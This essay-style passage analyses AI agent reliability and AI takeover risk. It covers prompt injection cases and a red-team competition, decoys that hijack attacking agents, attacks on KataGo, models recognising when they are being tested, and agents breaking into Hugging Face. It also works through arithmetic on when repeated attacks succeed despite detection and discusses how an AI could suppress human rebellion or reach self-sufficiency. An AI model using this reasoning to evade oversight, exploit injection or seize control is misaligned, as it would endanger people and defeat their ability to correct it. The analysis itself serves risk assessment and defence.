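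In a later experiment, Anthropic's *project deal* (2026), Claude agents traded with one another on people's behalf. One agent, whose owner had allowed it to buy itself a present, offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, and the seller, another Claude agent, responded enthusiastically. The experiment shows that agents can make deals with friendly counterparts, but it hardly tests whether they can detect dishonest ones.

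*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft and Arizona State University, studied cheating on a larger scale, in a simulated market where some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. Under ideal search conditions, the best models came close to the best possible outcome, but they did much worse as the market grew. All of them tended to accept the first offer, so replying quickly helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality.

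In runs with 100 customers and 300 businesses, fake reviews and awards influenced the AI buyers, and some attacks could redirect their payments to a dishonest seller, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Open-Sources ‘Magentic Marketplace’ After Tests Show AI Agents Are Easily Manipulated*. But the models differed a lot. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every manipulation, while GPT-4o could be tricked into sending all its payments to the dishonest seller. All these models are now more than a year old.

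### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

The attacks that redirected payments used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something an agent will read. A language model receives its owner's instructions and everything else as text, and it can confuse the two. For example, a web page might include white text on a white background telling any AI that reads it to send its owner's files to a stranger. In 2025 the company Aim Security showed that one email could make Microsoft's office assistant leak a user's data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and nobody is known to have exploited it.

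The same year, the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which people attacked 22 AI agents with about 1.8 million prompts. Only about 3% of the prompts, or more than 60,000, made an agent break its rules, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

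Newer models are harder to fool. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model roughly matched or outperformed Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, although it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. OpenAI said in late 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, would probably never disappear completely.

Defenders can turn this weakness against an attacking AI, because it has to read a lot of text that they wrote. In 2024, researchers at George Mason University built Mantis, a decoy that answers an intruding agent with hidden instructions. These can keep the agent busy with useless steps or make it compromise its own computer. Mantis worked more than 95% of the time in their tests.

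Such traps may already be less effective. METR's *Notes* describes research from November 2026 that used AI agents to examine 55 sets of tests. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish tests of their behaviour from tests of their ability, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. An agent that can recognise a researcher's trap may also recognise a security team's, although decoys may be harder to spot when a company places them among thousands of genuine machines.

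### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

By 2022 the program KataGo was much stronger at Go than any person. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it, by having it repeatedly play a copy of KataGo that didn't learn from the games. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat it.

The best-known trick was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games in 2023 without a computer's help.

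Other researchers and KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Pelrine and colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on positions of this kind, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the design of its neural network. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood new attackers trained against the improved program. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

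KataGo had played tens of millions of games against itself, with perfect feedback and no harm from losing, but it had not trained against an opponent who played differently. This is a serious warning that an AI may seem superhuman in tests and still be vulnerable to somebody who studies it.

But the result also shows how a weaker player can beat a far stronger one, which sceptics about AI takeovers think unlikely. The attacker needed a copy of its victim to practise on. An AI could have a copy of a company's software, but not of a government, including its internal disputes and secret plans. People fighting an AI might have a better opportunity, because its developer would normally have a copy of its weights and could test traps on that copy.

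### One attempt or two hundred

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of working, and one failure ruins it. The chance that the whole plan works is

0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36

or about 36%. To have a 90% chance overall, the agent would need to get each step right 99.5% of the time.

If the agent notices every failed step and retries it once, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole plan about 95% of the time. If it notices only half of its failures, the plan succeeds about 59% of the time. Good feedback and reversible mistakes can therefore matter more than a modest gain in skill, which helps explain why agents do so well at programming.

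Now suppose an attack has only a 2% chance of working, but the attacker can try it on 200 targets. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.98

or about 98%. A system that nearly always fails can be almost certain to succeed once.

It is a large assumption that repeated attempts are independent. If an attack always works on 2% of networks and never on the others, trying it 200 times on one randomly chosen network still has a 2% chance of success, while trying it on 200 randomly chosen networks has about a 98% chance of working at least once. Agents behave partly like this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people around two hours and always failed at another third. More attempts helped only with the rest, so an attacker gains more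 from having many targets than from attacking one repeatedly.

The calculation also assumes that a failure does not end the campaign. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that a failed attempt alerts somebody who can stop all the later ones. If the attacker otherwise keeps trying for as long as it takes, the chance of eventual success is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

With *p* at 2%, the results are:

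| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 100% | 2% |

Hacking usually belongs near the top of the table. A hospital that repels an attack rarely gets the attackers arrested, especially if they live abroad, and the next hospital may not hear about it. The worst that usually happens to a gang is that a security company publishes details of its tools and other organisations block them, and the gang can then change the tools. Agents' unreliability is therefore weak protection against mass harm through cyberattacks, at least where one success is enough.

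A contest with governments belongs nearer the bottom. An AI that tried and failed to take control of a country would give that country's government, and others, a reason to switch off data centres, arrest its helpers and replace its successors with something safer, so the next country would not be an independent attempt. If it tried many countries at once to avoid this, each part of a complicated plan would have to work at about the same time, and the arithmetic of the 20 steps would apply.

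However, a failed attempt protects people only if somebody understands it and is willing to act. The cult Aum Shinrikyo released what it hoped were deadly bacteria several times in the early 1990s. Neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings in Tokyo, but the authorities did not work out what it was doing. The cult later killed people with the nerve agent sarin in 1994 and 1995. OpenAI also let its July test continue after a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity.

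Once an AI had taken control, people would be the ones making repeated attempts, and the AI would have to defeat every one. With a 95% chance of defeating each of 20 independent rebellions, it would survive them all only about 36% of the time. It would therefore have a strong reason to remove people's ability to rebel rather than wait for each attempt, and if it succeeded, this calculation would no longer apply.

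To cause extinction, an AI would have to kill every group of survivors. If it had a 99% chance of killing each of a hundred isolated groups, its chance of killing them all would be about 37%. But an AI in permanent control could keep trying, so opponents reduce the risk of extinction mainly by preventing a lasting loss of control, except where the attempt relies on a single release of something like a pathogen.

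### Can agents get past these limits?

One reply is that reliability is rising along with other capabilities. METR finds very similar trends for the lengths of task that agents complete 50% and 80% of the time, and expects higher levels of reliability to follow. In 2025 Toby Ord suggested a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. Under this model, an agent that completes half of all eight-hour tasks would reach 99% reliability on them once it could complete half of all tasks 69 times as long. The length of task it completes half the time would have to double about six times, which would take two years if each doubling takes four months.

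So high reliability would arrive only somewhat late. But the model is too simple because it leaves out tasks that an agent always fails, and METR's trends come from tasks without opponents. Naam also reports that, on OpenAI's real tasks, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. If that continued, two years would be far too short for messy work.

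Simulations could supply the missing practice. For hacking, a copy of the target's software is often enough, but a simulated customer or government is only as realistic as its model of how people behave. After running its shop, Anthropic concluded that simulations "only get you so far", because real customers kept producing situations nobody had thought of. Companies can train agents against other AIs that try to cheat them, and with such training the shopkeeper would probably have lost less tungsten. Yet repeated training of that kind did not make KataGo safe from new attackers, even though the rules of Go never change.

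Defenders also face opponents and uncertainty. A security team has to stop every serious attack, and an official may have to decide whether to shut down a data centre based on a few odd messages in a log. People fall for forged documents and fake video calls too. An AI would only have to make fewer decisive mistakes than the people trying to stop it.

For now, a mistake is more serious for an AI than for a government trying to stop it. A government that shuts down a data centre because of a false alarm loses money but can switch it on again, whereas an AI that reveals its plans too early may lose every computer it runs on. The government's advantage will shrink if hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on the same AI, because switching it off by mistake could then kill people, so officials would have good reason to hesitate.

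## Could AI systems keep going without human labour?

Every AI today runs on chips that people make, install, power and repair. People can stop an AI by switching off its data centre, but they could also stop it by no longer doing this work. An AI that killed everyone would soon stop running too, unless machines could do all of the work instead.

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after all humans suddenly died. This depends on the AIs' equipment as well as their abilities. An AI capable of running the power grid would not be self-sufficient if people still ran it and the power stations had no robots. Cotra expects the gap between having the abilities and being self-sufficient to last a couple of years at most, because AI companies and chipmakers would rush to automate their work. She chose this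 milestone for its link to extinction, because AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would be "taking themselves down with us".

### What the machines would have to do

If people stopped working, AI systems would lose electricity first. Most power grids would probably fail within days without operators, and a data centre's diesel generators usually have fuel for one to three days. Even if AIs could use robots to keep the power on, they would also have to replace broken hardware. During 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded about 220 interruptions caused by faults in the chips or their memory.

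The AIs could at first multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit onto the same chips. Once those gains ran out, Cotra explains, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto them, and build more data centres and power stations. Much of the purest quartz comes from mines around one small town in North Carolina. The most advanced etching machines come from a single Dutch company. Each has more than 100,000 parts, which thousands of suppliers make with their own machines. Robots would have to work in all these places, and build and repair one another. Over centuries, the AIs would also have to find new raw materials and prepare for solar storms, which can knock out power grids. Cotra says AIs clearly cannot do all this today.

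### Ten years or fifty

She nevertheless thinks self-sufficient AI could arrive within five years and is more likely than not within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee has written for years about robots and self-driving cars, which always took longer than he expected. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's wheeled robots were delivering lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though he knows of no major invention they still needed. He thinks that even after somebody builds a humanoid robot that can do everything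 a person can, it will take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

Cotra expects companies to automate software and physical production in parallel, while AI becomes much more intelligent. Their dates differ in large part because they disagree about what is wrong with today's robots.

### Bodies or minds?

Cotra leans towards thinking that robots have adequate hardware but that the AI controlling them is poor. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful, and automated AI research could produce that AI. Lee thinks the hardware is also far from good enough. In that case, faster AI research would help less, because somebody would still have to develop better robot hands and build factories to make them.

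Newman (2026) notes in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a human hand can move in about two dozen independent ways and has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands match this range of movement, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but none of these sensors stand up to heavy use. Newman thinks controlling a hand may be as hard as building one. He also warns against judging robots by demonstration videos, which may show the one success in a hundred attempts.

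One way to separate the two problems is to let a person control the robot. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried the humanoid NEO in October 2025, it took five minutes to put three items into a dishwasher, even with a human operator steering it. That supports Lee's view, though an operator who can't feel what the robot touches may use its body less well than a good AI would.

Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs. The quality of the hands may therefore matter less than the cost of the whole robot.

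### Fifty thousand robots a year

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots there are. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives two estimates of worldwide shipments, 19,100 and 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's figure of more than 30,000 for China alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites another Chinese industry report that puts China's total above 40,000. Counterpoint Research, which made the 22,000 estimate, has since counted more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter (DIGITIMES, *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊*, 2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, Counterpoint's total for the year will be a little over 50,000.

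By July, the bank Morgan Stanley had raised its forecast for China's humanoid robot shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*).

Few of these robots do the kind of work that self-sufficiency requires. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026. More than 60% of the robots went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, and about 19% guided visitors or shoppers. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, which together come to about 4,000 robots.

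In August BMW was testing humanoids at its factory in South Carolina, but experts doubted that such robots would raise efficiency as much as supporters claim, according to The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026). People were still faster, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that even separating two pieces of fabric is hard for humanoids, because too much force distorts the cloth and too little lets it slip.

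Cotra asked Lee whether, once robots had good enough bodies, it would be right to extrapolate the growth in robot production. The projection depends heavily on the growth rate. If output starts at 50,000 robots a year and triples every year, it passes 100 million a year in 2033, compared with the roughly 90 million cars and trucks the world makes each year now. If it doubles every year, it gets there in 2037. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* notes that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years, and at that pace robot output would get there in 2048.

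Lee agrees that costs are fairly predictable once mass production has begun, but says that repairs are a separate problem. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth buying. *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (Life.ru, 2026), which summarises an article in The Economist, reports that one company hopes to make joints that last for 20 million bends. Such a joint would last about 15 months if it bent every two seconds, day and night.

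Frequent breakdowns can make a robot a bad purchase, but they would not necessarily stop an AI population from surviving. If 100 million robots each broke down once a week and each repair took an hour, about 600,000 robots working round the clock could do all the repairs. Those robots would need to be capable of the work, though, and other machines would have to make an enormous number of spare parts.

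### Could machines run a chip factory?

Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

In 2023 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, postponed production at its first new factory in Arizona by a year because it could not find enough skilled workers. It brought technicians from Taiwan to help, and production later began. This shows that chipmaking knowledge can be transferred to a new site, but in this case people who already had that knowledge helped to transfer it.

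Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work while the specialists are still there, because they badly want more chips than TSMC can make. Alternatively, AIs might learn well enough to start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that automation would bring large gains. He suspects that machines already do most of the routine work in these factories and that people remain mainly to fix them.

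Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that chips also depend on mines, transport and thousands of components, and that the incentive to automate some of these may be weaker. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots will do most of that work, much as one kind of training gave language models the ability to write code, hold a conversation and answer history questions. Her forecast depends on this, because training a separate system for every obscure job in the supply chain would take far longer, and a single essential job that nobody had automated could stop chip production.

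### How many people would be needed?

AIs might need far fewer people long before they become fully self-sufficient. Cotra and Lee discuss a system in which millions of robots do most of the work and a few people do the rest, wearing cameras and earpieces so that an AI can tell them what to do. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough. Lee thinks it would take far more, because the work is spread all over the world. If a robot in a Chilean mine can do 99% of a job, somebody still has to be at that mine for the other 1%. People also climb telephone poles and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect cables.

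Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people, and Lee did not object. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole AI production process and track how that number falls. Once it is down to thousands or hundreds, an AI could manage with a small group of willing or coerced people.

Cotra and Lee would look for somewhat different signs of progress. Cotra would count any automation in chip factories and power stations, whether or not the robots were humanoid. Lee expects specialised machines to spread anyway because they are usually cheaper, with people carrying parts to them and repairing them. He would need to see large numbers of humanoids to believe that robots were about to take over the remaining work. The growth in humanoid shipments is therefore some evidence against his forecast, but it would be much stronger evidence if most of the robots were in factories.

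### Without robots

Cotra also thinks AIs might become self-sufficient without a large robot workforce. A superintelligent AI could direct people and machines in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Bacteria show that something so small can reproduce from common materials, but nobody has designed anything comparable that could also build a computer.

Lee does not rule this out, but thinks it might take decades. He compares it with flight. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, yet engineers are nowhere near building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. This disagreement is about how quickly an AI far more intelligent than people could discover entirely new technology, and an AI's skill in programming does not settle it.

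### Forethought's three stages

Forethought describes how AI could transform physical production, starting with people and ending without them.

| Stage | Who does the physical work | Possible speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following an AI's instructions | A one-time increase in output of about 10 times |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots, which also build more robots | The number of robots doubles in about a year at first, then faster |
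| Nanotechnology | Very small machines that copy themselves | Doubling in days or weeks |

In the first stage, cameras and microphones let an AI watch each worker and give advice in real time. Forethought estimates that the best manual workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average in the same firm, and that the best firms are about three times as productive as the average. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. Multiplying these factors gives a roughly tenfold increase in output. This is probably too high, since leading firms may also have better machines and products, which other firms would not gain by advising their workers.

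For the second stage, Forethought starts from American factories, which each year produce about half the value of their own buildings and equipment. If they made only more factories and equipment, they would double in two years, and good AI management might shorten this to one. Forethought also considers a $100,000 robot that works as well as a highly productive person, day and night. It would do about $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months, but the cost of building new factories lengthens the doubling time to about a year. The actual number of robots in the world last took six years to double. Power stations and mines also produce less each year relative to their cost than factories do, so an economy that had to build them as well would probably grow more slowly.

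The estimate for the third stage comes from biology, where fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These examples show that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but they give no reason to expect that machines will soon do the same.

The first of the three stages is the closest to what today's AI can do, because it requires better thinking but not better robots. An AI at this stage would direct much of the world's physical work while still depending completely on people.

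### Using what people have built

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, do not think this dependence would hold an AI back for long. In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the book's website, they say that an AI could use human infrastructure until it had something better. It could take control of our computers and industrial machines instead of having to invent them. It could use existing robots to build better robot factories, and existing laboratories to make its own biotechnology. They add that an AI would start with the industry that humans had to build from nothing after starting out on the savannah.

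This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI must build its own civilisation before it becomes dangerous. But even on this argument, the AI would depend on people for a while, and humanity took tens of thousands of years to progress from the savannah. How long the AI would take depends on the questions Cotra and Lee disagree on.

It would also have to avoid being stopped in the meantime. In a discussion with readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee argued that an AI could not simply hire people and start building factories for killer robots. A large factory needs a permit, the local authorities will want to meet the chief executive, and the workers will realise what they are making. An AI that already ran ordinary robot factories for their owners would find it much easier to make killer robots, because the factories would already have permits and a legitimate purpose.

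### What dependence rules out

As long as AIs need people, an AI that wants to survive and understands its situation has no reason to kill everyone, but it may still have reasons to kill a great many. If AIs needed 50 million workers, their self-interest would protect those workers but not necessarily the other eight billion people. The workers need food, medicine and spare parts from everyone else, so killing most of humanity would probably ruin the AIs too. A cyberattack or a pandemic that killed a few million people would not ruin them.

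AIs' dependence on human labour is even weaker protection against loss of control, since rulers have always depended on the people they rule. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work. Lee expects that a society in which an AI makes all the major decisions and people carry them out will become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people. He hopes people would not put up with it.

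### Could people simply refuse?

If AIs needed human workers, those workers could strike. In the 1780s, about half a million enslaved people did nearly all the work in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, and outnumbered the white colonists by more than ten to one. The planters kept control for about a century through extreme violence, but their dependence on enslaved labour left them surrounded by people who could end their rule. The enslaved people rose up in 1791 and had won their independence by 1804.

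An AI would have some advantages over the planters. It could read everyone's messages, so it might learn of a strike before it began. It could also reward the technicians who kept its data centres running. A strike that cut off its electricity would also cut off hospitals and waterworks. With fewer essential workers, it would have fewer people to watch or bribe, although each of them could do more damage by refusing to work.

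People could also lose the ability to manage without the AI. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that if robots take over the repair of infrastructure, too few trained people may be left to restore it after an attack. They also warn that a single software update could put millions of robots under an enemy's control, and recommend specialised robots over general-purpose ones. One of Lee's readers proposed banning robots with human dexterity, so that computers would always need people to maintain them. Such a ban would be easier to enforce than limits on software, because inspectors can see what a robot's hands can do, but it would be very expensive and every major country would have to join.

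### An AI that miscalculates or does not care

An AI might wrongly believe it was self-sufficient. It could test its robots in one factory or region, but it could hardly test whether the world's supply chain would work without people until they were gone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face misjudged something much simpler when they broke in to learn about a check that did not exist. An AI that misjudged its supply of spare parts could kill everyone and then slowly fail.

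Another AI might not value its own survival. Survival is useful for most aims, but not for one the AI expects to achieve before it stops running. A person who wanted to kill everyone could also use an AI without caring what happened to it afterwards.

In these cases, dependence on human labour doesn't remove the AI's motive or opportunity to start killing people, but it does make killing everyone hard. If the power failed while people were still alive on remote islands, the AI could not find and kill them, which is why RAND's researchers required it to be able to survive without human maintainers. The exceptions are methods that need no further help once started, such as a pathogen that reached every refuge by itself, or enough long-lasting warming gas to make the Earth uninhabitable.
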